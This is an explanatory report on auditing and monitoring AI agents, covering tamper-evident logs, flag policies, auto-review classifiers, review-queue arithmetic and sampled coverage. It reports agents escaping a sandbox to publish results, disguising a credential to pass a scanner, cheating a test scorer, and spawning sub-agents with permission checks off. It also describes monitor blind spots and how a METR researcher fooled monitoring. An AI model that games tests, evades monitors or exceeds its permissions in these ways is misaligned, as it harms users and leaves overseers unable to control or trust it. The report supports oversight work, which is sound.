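People who might face blame for an action have a reason to change the log. A hash chain makes many such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any record into a short fingerprint that changes if the record does. Each fingerprint covers both the current record and the previous fingerprint:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)
```

The chain begins with a fixed value, h₀. Suppose a log holds three records: the grant, the deletion and the flag. The software computes h₁ from h₀ and the grant, h₂ from h₁ and the deletion, and h₃ from h₂ and the flag. If someone later changes the file path in the deletion record, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets a different h₂ from the stored one. If that person also replaces h₂, h₃ no longer matches. Removing the deletion record or swapping two records also causes a mismatch.

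*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a chain that also uses a secret key, so nobody without the key can compute a valid fingerprint. The check caught all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in short logs.

The chain does not protect its newest entries. If someone removes the flag and h₃, the entries for the grant and the deletion still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, adds that an administrator who controls both the log and the checking software can rewrite the chain from any point and recompute every later fingerprint. The usual remedy is to periodically send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to someone else. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a service that authorises agents' actions, provides for storing the fingerprint on an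 outside system that does not allow changes. Entries added since the last copy was sent remain unprotected.

Entries can also disappear by accident. Shaw set a database to confirm each entry slightly before writing it to disk, and then crashed it. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out, but every chain still passed its check. When the service waited for the disk before answering, Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs with crashes, network failures and full storage. The wait took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer could get about 58 decisions a second on the laptop Shaw used. With this setting, agents also stop whenever the log is unavailable. By default, the product Shaw tested instead lets the action run and notes the gap.

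A log can lose more records when several agents write to it at the same time. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two simultaneous writers silently lost about 10% of records and eight lost about 31%.

A hash chain cannot reveal an action that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly does not aim for completeness. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and usually writes the log. In 14 runs the altered harness left out something the model had written, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the false records after the harness wrote them.

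### Why a log needs a second writer

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Such records can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects a reply if the model requests several tool calls at once, and it stores neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 ordinary runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Such errors were less common across several agents, where 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader.

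In tests by Dai and colleagues, comparing a record with a second one exposed alterations much better than careful reading did. When they changed one item in each of 115 records, panels of three people noticed 37% of the changes and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. For the comparison, the researchers kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, and looked for entries that appeared in only one of the two. On previously unseen records, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records.

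Zhao gives a general argument for why a second writer is necessary. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. If the agent sent one unapproved email and did not log it, its log would be identical to the log of a March without that email, so an auditor could not tell from the log which happened. Signatures and hash chains would not help, because they would be identical too. One well-documented unapproved email is enough to disprove the claim, but to support it the auditor needs an independent record, such as a mail gateway's log, that would have shown any unapproved email.

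The gateway must be outside the agent's control, and every email must pass through it. A ledger of messages between harness and model would also miss a deletion that another program made later. Companies therefore need a second system to record each type of action they expect to answer for. In the deletion record, that system is the storage service. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but, as Zhao notes, it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

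### Whether to keep the agent's reasoning

The deletion record shows what the agent did to the clinic's file but not whether it recognised the contents as X-rays. The agent's written reasoning, if stored, might contain a line such as "these look like medical images, but they are older than 90 days". A reviewer who read that would know the agent had noticed the problem and needed clearer instructions about what to do next.

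The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, recommends that developers make agents auditable by recording inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The organisation that deploys the agent should protect the logs and set up alerts, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents should keep their audit trails consistent. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory. They drew on companies' documents and published research, and did not test which records help reviewers most.

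A reasoning trace is text that the model generates, and it may leave out what led to the action. The agents in the Hugging Face incident showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, but a model that had learned people act on its reasoning might write it differently.

Reviewers may also give the agent's words too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to read agents' records and mark which evidence rested on more than the agent's own statements. The models overestimated the share of such evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. When the researchers asked one model what had happened in the runs with an invented sentence, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time. The agent's reasoning is therefore most useful for deciding where to look. Brandt could use it to find when the agent considered the X-rays, but should rely on the storage service's entry for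 what happened to them.

Full traces are also risky to keep. They can contain customers' data, passwords and detailed records of how employees work, which makes them attractive to intruders and easy to use for surveillance. Only nine of the 63 public descriptions that Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly addressed privacy or surveillance. They recommend giving each role its own view of the same action, so that a developer might see the whole trajectory, while the clinic might see only the part about its file, the authority for the deletion and how to get it corrected.

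Other designs limit what the log contains. Fatouros and colleagues store references to sensitive evidence instead of copies where possible. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of each entry and makes them unrecoverable after a set period, but keeps the fingerprints and decisions so that the chain still passes its check. An auditor can then confirm that the service allowed a deletion but can no longer read the details. If the period is short, the details may be gone before anyone needs them. Anthropic's earliest incident was about three months old when staff found it, and they could not have read the transcripts if the company had erased them after 30 days.

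## Choosing whether a flag records, pauses or blocks

In the invented deletion record, the flag came 33 seconds after the deletion, and the clinic kept its X-rays only because the file was recoverable. Whoever sets up a monitor has to decide beforehand whether its flags will record, pause or block actions, and the right choice depends on the agent's actions as much as on the monitor's accuracy.

### What a flag can do

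The least restrictive option is to record the flag in a log, which may help investigators later if the system actually keeps the record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, used for about 50,000 people, that turned off both blocking and the recording of flagged conversations. Anthropic could find those conversations afterwards only by searching the raw transcripts. The case involved chats rather than agents' actions, but a company that switches an agent's monitor from blocking to recording could make the same mistake and turn off both.

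A flag can also put a trajectory in a queue for someone to read later. Anthropic does this with its internal agents. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that discussed the company's August 2026 risk report, a second automated stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers. The flags this stage discards are in effect only recorded. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* calls this kind of monitoring "offline" because reviewers see actions only after they have run. It recommends that companies publish how long they take to detect an attack.

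An alert reaches a person sooner, but the agent keeps working while that person investigates. OpenAI's responders were in this position on 27 June. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI has since tightened the arrangement. Detectors that use little computing power check all the text a model generates and pass possible concerns to automated investigators that use more. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

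The two remaining effects, a pause and a block, both interrupt the agent. A pause halts the whole session, whereas a block refuses one action and lets the agent try something else. A block therefore causes little disruption when the monitor is wrong, but it gives a persistent agent another attempt, like the one that got around OpenAI's network controls on 9 July.

### Blocking single actions in Codex and Claude Code

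Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox. It needs approval to act outside the sandbox, for example to contact a blocked website or edit files in another folder. With a feature called auto-review, a separate AI agent answers these approval requests instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox, and auto-review examined the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user therefore had three interruptions instead of 720.

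With each denial, the agent receives a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result another way. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the system ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

Trębacz and colleagues report that auto-review denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of invented attacks that used planted text to try to make the agent run hostile code or leak data. They warn that auto-review examines only requests to act outside the sandbox, so an agent could do damage inside it without review. A model deliberately hiding its intentions could also write a request that looked harmless.

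Claude Code's auto mode draws its boundary differently. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without a check, and sends other actions, including shell commands, to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the second reasons about the same action more carefully and makes the final decision. Anthropic published these error rates:

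| | Acceptable actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It would probably have allowed the X-ray deletion too, since an engineer had asked for old files to be deleted and the X-rays were old.

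Auto mode did much worse in a harsher test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 system administration scenarios, which varied how much an action could affect and how risky it was. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some of the missed actions were of kinds that never go to the classifier, but the miss rate was still about 70% among those that should. Auto mode therefore blocked about the same share of excessive actions (19%) as acceptable ones, so in these scenarios a block did not indicate whether the agent had overstepped.

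The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models have since come out. Its scenarios also seem to focus on ambiguous authority, which is auto mode's known weakness, while Anthropic's 10,000 calls came from ordinary work. A company whose agents mostly do system administration should expect a rate between the two results and measure its own.

### Pausing whole sessions

OpenAI's July 2026 monitor for long-running models can pause a session when the whole trajectory suggests that the model is getting around a restriction.

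OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but it gives little indication of how often the monitor would miss a new problem, because OpenAI gives no rates and a replayed model doesn't always misbehave in the same way. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has been tuning it to interrupt less.

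One of the misses shows that a trajectory monitor is bad at catching a single drastic command with no long build-up. The model had several stuck processes and responded with a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on that machine. "Low-severity" describes the outcome fairly, but the outcome was partly luck, because the command timed out before it took effect.

Auto mode is better suited to such a command because it checks actions before they run. At Anthropic, it stopped an agent from killing processes on about 2,000 pods (units of running software). It also blocked deletions that would have destroyed training jobs using hundreds of GPUs. Checking individual actions works less well against an agent that spreads misconduct over many harmless-looking steps, as OpenAI's model did when it disguised a credential to get past a scanner, so a company whose agents can do both kinds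 of damage needs both kinds of monitor.

### Reasons to let a flagged agent continue

False positives add up quickly in long tasks. At Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 1,000 acceptable actions would have about four wrongly blocked. If each block halted the session and the errors were independent, about 98% of such sessions would stop at least once. Anthropic avoids this by returning the refusal to the agent, so a false positive usually leads to just one retry. The system stops the agent and turns to a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. The false positive rate is therefore a good reason not to pause on every flag, but a weak reason not to block flagged actions.

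People also get rid of safeguards that annoy them. OpenAI wrote of its automated code reviewer that a slow or noisy system "will be bypassed", and it accepted somewhat more missed bugs to reduce false alarms. Before auto-review, according to Trębacz and colleagues, a sizable minority of OpenAI's own Codex users had allowed every command that began with the word "python". Such a rule lets an agent do nearly anything, so a control that interrupts too often may protect a company less than one that interrupts less often.

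Another argument is that a company should learn how a monitor performs before trusting it to interrupt agents. Blocking makes this harder, because nobody sees what a stopped action would have done. But a company can learn a good deal from old logs without leaving its live agents unprotected. OpenAI measured auto-review's approval rate on stored actions from March 2026, before it released the feature in April. Ordinary logs contain few dangerous actions, so OpenAI also had to invent some. A trial period with live agents is most useful for learning what old logs can't show, such as how often engineers override the monitor.

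Blocking can also teach a model what its monitor detects. This matters most in training, where a model that gets past the monitor and earns a reward may learn to do it again. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that when the company added a classifier to its riskier training environments, it modified the design to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier. A silent flag has a real advantage in training and a smaller one in deployment, where a model can still read a refusal and try another route within the same session.

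### Reasons to stop it

If a flag only records an action, the damage may be done before anyone reads it. Researchers can learn about an agent's habits by reviewing 50 trajectories a week, but that won't save a storage volume that is deleted in nine seconds.

A company may also count a warning as a safeguard even if the warning can't stop anything. Before the July incidents, Anthropic relied largely on the configuration of its test environments to contain its models. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic could have truthfully said that it monitored its evaluations, even though in most of them no monitor could have stopped an agent that reached a real company's systems.

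It is harder to show that warnings make people careless, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported that staff took a risk because a monitor was running. Their incidents show that a warning can exist for weeks, or evidence for months, without changing what an agent does. That is reason enough to list observation and interruption separately when describing a system's safeguards.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

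A simple calculation can settle many of these disagreements. Let p be the probability that the flagged activity is harmful, C the cost of interrupting acceptable work, and L the loss that an interruption prevents if the activity is harmful. Interrupting wastes (1 − p) × C on average, and letting the agent continue loses p × L on average. Interrupting is worthwhile when the loss exceeds the waste:

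```
p × L > (1 − p) × C
p × (C + L) > C
p > C / (C + L)
```

Suppose interrupting the hosting company's agent costs $20, mostly for a few minutes of an engineer's time. If the storage service keeps deleted files, a mistaken deletion might cost $200 to find and reverse. Stopping the agent is then worthwhile only if the chance that the flag is right exceeds 20/220, or about 9%. If the deletion is permanent and the clinic loses $100,000, that threshold falls to 20/100,020, or about 0.02%. A flag with a 1% chance of being right therefore justifies stopping the permanent deletion but not the recoverable one.

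Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, use the same rule, a standard one in decision theory, to study AI models that review code. Their results suggest that the monitor should estimate p without being told C and L, and that ordinary software should then apply the threshold. They asked four AI reviewers for the probability that a patch (a proposed code change) would fail. When the instructions treated accepting a bad patch as ten times worse than rejecting a good one, the reported probabilities for the same patches moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. For one reviewer, the shift was not clearly larger than the variation between identical requests. All four reviewers' decisions led to greater losses than rejecting every patch would have. Applying the threshold in software to probabilities from the neutral instructions reduced the losses for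 all four.

Even then, the software accepted at most 2.25% of the patches. Half of the patches in the test were bad, and the reviewers were rarely confident enough in a good one to put its risk below the 9% threshold. An agent's monitor can have the same problem when L is very large. If one permanent deletion in 1,000 is a mistake, the risk before the monitor checks is already 0.1%, five times the threshold of 0.02%. The hosting company should then ask for approval before every permanent deletion, unless its monitor is good enough to bring the risk below the threshold.

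Auto mode's published error rates are barely good enough. If a monitor misses 17% of harmful deletions and wrongly stops 0.4% of acceptable ones, a deletion it clears has a 0.017% chance of being harmful, slightly below the threshold. With the rates from the harsher test, the chance stays at about 0.1%, so the company should keep asking for approval. It would still need approvers who read each request carefully, even after reviewing many.

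The formula is reliable only if both amounts are accurate. A pause may cost far more than $20 if it leaves a database half-converted or holds up thousands of other agents. L is usually a guess. Here the hosting company pays C while the clinic bears much of L, and a company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high.

The rule also treats each interruption separately. A threshold of 0.02% would allow thousands of false alarms for each disaster prevented, and engineers would probably disable the monitor long before the disaster came. When the rule leads to that many interruptions, reducing L, for example by making deletions recoverable, is usually better than continuing to interrupt people.

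### What a late flag can still save

An interruption prevents only the harm that has not yet happened. If s is the share of the harm that is still avoidable when the interruption takes effect, the threshold becomes:

```
p > C / (C + s × L)
```

Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to examine each flag, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. A permanent deletion that takes nine seconds will finish long before the reviewer decides. For that file, s is zero and the threshold is 100%, so however certain the reviewer is, stopping the agent is worthwhile only to protect other files.

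Now suppose an agent is steadily copying confidential records and would do $100,000 of harm over four hours. Stopping it after 30 minutes prevents $87,500 of that harm, and the threshold rises only from 0.020% to 0.023%. The review is still useful, but if the flag is real, the agent does $12,500 of harm in the first half-hour.

Pausing the agent at the start of the review would save that $12,500 as well. To compare the two options, the company can replace L with the harm expected during the review. With C still at $20, it should pause first if the chance of harm exceeds 20/12,520, or about 0.16%. At a 1% chance, letting the agent run during the review would lose $125 on average, while pausing it would waste about $20.

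A large experiment can reverse the result. If halting tens of thousands of agents for half an hour cost $50,000, the company would need to be 80% sure before pausing them to prevent $12,500 of harm. This may be part of why OpenAI's responders let the run continue on 27 June. But an agent that has escaped its sandbox could do much more than $12,500 of harm in half an hour, and most of it would fall on other people.

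In practice, misconduct rarely does harm at a steady rate. An internal OpenAI model that was supposed to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox and then published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. All the harm came from publishing, so a 30-minute review that began with the first probing would have finished half an hour before any harm was done. Under OpenAI's August targets, staff might have received the alert after 30 minutes and decided on a pause after 60, just as the model was publishing. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own entries to a public competition.

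People had much more time to act in the Hugging Face incident. According to Ryan Greenblatt's summary (2026) of the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, the agents took less than four hours to develop a general way of cheating on the test, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Either 30-minute period would have been short by comparison, provided the monitor raised the flag early and somebody acted on it.

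### Letting reversibility and speed decide

Reversibility determines how large L is, and speed determines how much of it a person can still prevent. In most cases, these two factors are enough to choose whether a flag records, pauses or blocks without estimating a probability.

| | People can undo the result | People cannot undo the result |
|---|---|---|
| The action finishes in seconds | Record or queue the flag. Example: deleting a file that stays recoverable for a month | Block the action or ask for approval first. Example: permanently deleting a volume |
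| The activity unfolds over hours | Alert someone while the agent continues. Example: moving files into the wrong folders | Pause the agent, then review. Example: looking for a way out of a sandbox |

A queue is safe only if someone reads it while the flagged actions can still be undone. Weekly reviews would work for deleted files that stay recoverable for a month, but not for files that are permanently lost after three days. Many small reversible actions can also add up to a serious loss, so the monitor should be able to alert someone when a dozen flags in the queue come from the same agent.

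Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions similarly. Low-risk, reversible actions run without supervision, medium-risk actions run while the system notifies an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. It uses impact and reversibility but leaves out speed, which is a weakness for medium-risk actions because notifying an operator about one that takes two seconds amounts to recording it. Fatouros and colleagues would also send an action to a person when the agent has low confidence in it, which helps only if the agent's confidence predicts its errors well.

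AWS also recommends deciding what happens when a reviewer does not answer. The request can go to another reviewer or fall back to a safe default, so the agent does not wait indefinitely. For a permanent deletion, the safe default is to keep the volume. For an agent halfway through moving a database, the safe default may be to finish the current step and then stop.

It is often hard to tell from a command whether its effects can be undone. At PocketOS, one call deleted both the database and its backups, and a monitor designed on the assumption that the backups would survive would have put the flag in the wrong category. The cloud provider could have removed the doubt about whether deletions were reversible by keeping every deleted volume for a few days. That would also have limited the damage from deletions that no monitor flagged.

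### When a monitor should gain the power to pause

The same threshold can be used to decide when a monitor that only records flags should start pausing the agent. Before that change, reviewers can check its flags and work out its precision, the share that are real concerns. If precision is above the threshold, pausing on a flag prevents more loss than it causes. Suppose the hosting company checks 200 flags on recoverable deletions, where the threshold is 9%. If 30 flags are real, precision is 15% and the monitor should be able to pause the agent. If only five are real, precision is 2.5%, and the company should keep the flags in a queue and improve the monitor.

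This kind of trial makes little sense for permanent deletions. Even if the first 100 flags were all false, the true precision could be as high as 3%, which is 150 times the threshold of 0.02%. The company would need about 15,000 false flags in a row to be reasonably sure that stopping the agent was not worthwhile, and a single real deletion during the trial could cost $100,000. The company should let the monitor block these actions from the first day and use old logs to reduce the false positives.

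Changing a flag from recording to pausing or blocking can require engineering work as well as a policy change. A monitor that reads the log after each action cannot block anything until engineers place it between the agent and its tools, and it must then be fast enough not to delay every step. A monitor that only pauses sessions doesn't have to sit there, but it needs a reliable way to halt the agent, and somebody must have the authority to let the agent resume.

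Anthropic made this change to its cybersecurity evaluations in August 2026. It built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is harsher than auto mode's refusal, but it suits an evaluation, where a false positive wastes one test run and a missed detection could harm someone outside the test. OpenAI introduced its rule on pausing the same month. Both companies set up their monitors to stop agents only after agents had broken into other organisations' systems, although the agents' speed and reach were reasons to do so before the tests began.

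## Running the review: how many flags, how many people, what gets missed

Even when a monitor can stop an agent by itself, a person has to decide whether the agent may continue. People also have to read the flags that don't stop the agent. These flags usually go into a review queue, which reviewers work through in order of urgency. A company can estimate in advance how many flags will reach the queue and how many harmful actions will not reach it.

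### From flag to verdict

Suppose the hosting company has asked an agent to tidy one customer's folder, and the monitor flags it for opening files in the dental clinic's folder instead. The monitor gives the flag a severity level, using rules that the company wrote beforehand. Severity should reflect how much harm could follow and how soon, not just how confident the monitor is. The company's levels might look like this:

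| Severity | Example | Deadline for a first look | If nobody looks in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An agent uses credentials that nobody gave it | 30 minutes | The system pauses the agent |
| High | An agent opens another customer's files | 4 hours | The on-call manager gets an alert |
| Medium | An agent deletes recoverable files outside its folder | 3 working days | The flag moves up a level |
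| Low | An agent retries a command after a refusal | Weekly batch | The flag stays in the log |

Each deadline has to fall while people can still prevent or undo the harm. The company also has to fill in the last column, because reviewers will let deadlines slip if nothing happens when they miss one.

An automated filter can check each flag before a person sees it. The filter may be another AI model that spends longer on each flag than the monitor could and has access to more information. For example, it might find that an agent has set off 40 flags in ten minutes and merge them into one. It should store the flags it discards so that people can check for mistakes.

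The reviewer then finds out what the agent did and whether anyone had authorised it, and records a verdict with reasons. Reviewers need more verdicts than "real" and "false", because false flags can need different fixes. Engineers would change the monitor's instructions if it had misinterpreted the action, but would give it access to customers' requests if it had interpreted the action correctly and lacked only the clinic's request for the work. Reviewers also need a "could not tell" option. Without one, a reviewer with a deadline will probably mark the flag as false, and the company won't learn that its log is incomplete.

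Engineers use the verdicts to revise the monitor, and they should rerun each new version on old flags to check that it still catches the real concerns. A wrong verdict can therefore leave a problem in place and also make the monitor worse. Anthropic found wrong dismissals in its training process, where models practise on simulated tasks called environments. Automated monitors had flagged some environments as faulty, for example because a model could cheat in them, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. If engineers had tuned the monitors on those verdicts, they would have taught the monitors to ignore real faults. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

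### What a million actions a day produce

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable ones. A reviewer needs five minutes per flag.

```
real flags:    10 × 0.90           = 9
false flags:   999,990 × 0.001     ≈ 1,000
review time:   1,009 × 5 minutes   ≈ 84 hours
```

If each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the company needs 14 reviewers every day. They will see about 111 false flags for every real one, even with a false positive rate of only 0.1%, because acceptable actions outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one.

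Adding a filter that keeps 95% of the real flags and drops 98% of the false ones leaves about 29 flags a day for a person to review, which takes 2.4 hours. Overall detection falls from 90% to 85.5%, because the filter discards one real flag roughly every two days. The filter is worth adding for most companies, but about 10 harmful actions a week now pass without a reviewer seeing them.

The filter cannot recover harmful actions the monitor missed, but it can remove false flags. A company with a good filter can therefore use a more sensitive monitor. The last column below assumes a monitor that catches 98% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones, followed by the same filter.

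| Per day | Monitor alone | Monitor and filter | Sensitive monitor and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flags that reach a reviewer | 9 | 8.55 | 9.31 |
| False flags that reach a reviewer | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Precision of the queue | 0.9% | 30% | 4.4% |
| Reviewer-hours | 84 | 2.4 | 17.4 |
| Overall detection | 90% | 85.5% | 93.1% |

Compared with the ordinary monitor and filter, the sensitive monitor finds about three more harmful actions every four days and takes 15 more hours of review each day, or roughly 20 hours per additional harmful action. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $100, finding each additional action costs $2,000. That is cheap if the action would have destroyed $100,000 worth of X-rays, but expensive if reversing it would have cost $200.

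These results depend heavily on the assumption that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag. That may be enough time to judge one command, but some concerns only make sense in the context of the whole trajectory. In a later assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that the model actively worked for about 10 to 34 hours in each run. If each of the 29 flags took an hour to understand, the daily review would take 29 hours instead of 2.4.

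A company with 2.4 hours of review work a day needs more than one part-time reviewer if a 30-minute deadline applies day and night. Somebody has to be available for all 168 hours of the week, which is more than four people's working weeks. Flags also arrive in bursts, often because many agents run into the same problem. If 12 critical flags arrive together, one reviewer can clear only six within 30 minutes. The company has to decide beforehand whether to call a second reviewer or pause the six agents whose flags are still waiting.

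Anthropic's own figures give a rough idea of how much a filter has to remove. The newsletter savvymonk reported that in early 2026 an AI supervisor reading the company's internal coding work raised roughly 10,000 flags a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 830 hours. By August, the company's researchers were reviewing about 50 trajectories a week after automated filtering. The ratio of the two figures does not measure how well the filter works, because they count different things and Anthropic had changed its monitors in between.

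Removing flags that have a known innocent source is an easy way to shorten a review queue, but it can hide the people the review is meant to catch. When Anthropic searched old contractor chats for dangerous biological content, its classifier flagged 1,197 transcripts, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and after it also set aside those from contractors hired to attack the model, only 62 were left to examine. But Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got one of those contractor jobs, and such a person would have been hardest to notice in the transcripts it set aside.

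A review queue becomes unmanageable when work arrives even slightly faster than reviewers finish it. If 35 hours of review arrive each day and the team can do 30, the backlog grows by five hours a day, and after six days each new flag waits a full day. Reviewing the most severe flags first keeps delays short for urgent ones for a while, but the rest wait longer and longer.

In spring 2026, Anthropic was building training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to judge every flag. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. This took a lot of time and work, but hurried reviewers would probably have wrongly dismissed more flags.

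### What OpenAI's multistage monitor checks

OpenAI's monitoring system of August 2026 first uses lightweight detectors called activation classifiers, which check a model's internal activity, rather than its text, for signs of trouble. Automated investigators then examine the model's tool actions, any available reasoning, and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

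OpenAI says the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the agents it monitors, though this varies a good deal between workloads. OpenAI doesn't break the figure down, but an invented example shows why the system works in stages. Suppose the classifiers use 5% as much computing power as the agents, and investigating a session uses as much as running it. Investigating 15% of sessions would then bring the total to 20%, while investigating every session would bring it to 105%.

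The cost also gives a company a reason to limit what it monitors. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, and left out some training and other work in which models used tools. For any model at least as capable as Sol, it now requires the new system for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. On 7 August, when OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

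OpenAI's post does not give the system's detection rate or false positive rate, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above with OpenAI's numbers. Its 30-minute alert target also starts only when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, so if the classifiers react only to an agent's fiftieth suspicious step, the time taken by the first 49 doesn't count.

### Activity that no monitor reads

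Companies read some kinds of activity in full and only sample others, whereas the worked example assumed that the monitor reads everything. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by ai.rud.is, lists the monitoring rates for Anthropic's internal use of its models. One monitor reads only what the model wrote, and another also reads what the model was responding to.

| Internal activity | Monitor | Share it reads |
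|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent software | Response only | All |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Tool calls with a significant effect, from common coding agents | Fuller | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with tool use | Fuller | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Fuller | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Sampling works better against repeated misconduct than against a single act. If an agent makes 10 harmful tool calls and the system samples each call independently with a probability of 25%, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of them. With one harmful call, the chance is 25%. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, even 10 harmful calls give only a 2% chance. The monitor must also recognise the call as harmful, possibly without having read the others.

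One incident in Anthropic's report happened entirely outside monitored activity. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, staff found out through the deletion, not through monitoring. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. By the end of August it had also extended its offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

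METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any person knowing or having allowed it. The pilot assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very robust. It expected that to change substantially within months.

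According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), monitoring at the four companies had caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied and a person could disable or fool it. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, did so with modest effort. METR still thinks current models would find this very hard, because they have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. Monitors reading the researcher's own notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. This is a good argument for monitoring agents' reasoning as well as their actions, though the argument will weaken if models learn to plan without writing anything down.

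METR also found that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. That is reassuring only if someone starts an investigation, which normally happens after a flag, a complaint or visible damage. If the monitors don't cover the activity, the company may not investigate until the damage is visible.

METR says that companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. They could also remove non-public details, and METR mentioned removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important. Readers can therefore learn that the quality of monitoring varied, but not which company had the worst monitoring.

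### What a clean sample can rule out

A company may want to check its monitor by reading some of the actions the monitor did not flag. If the team carefully reads 1,000 of them, picked at random, and finds nothing wrong, it can rule out frequent misses but not rare ones.

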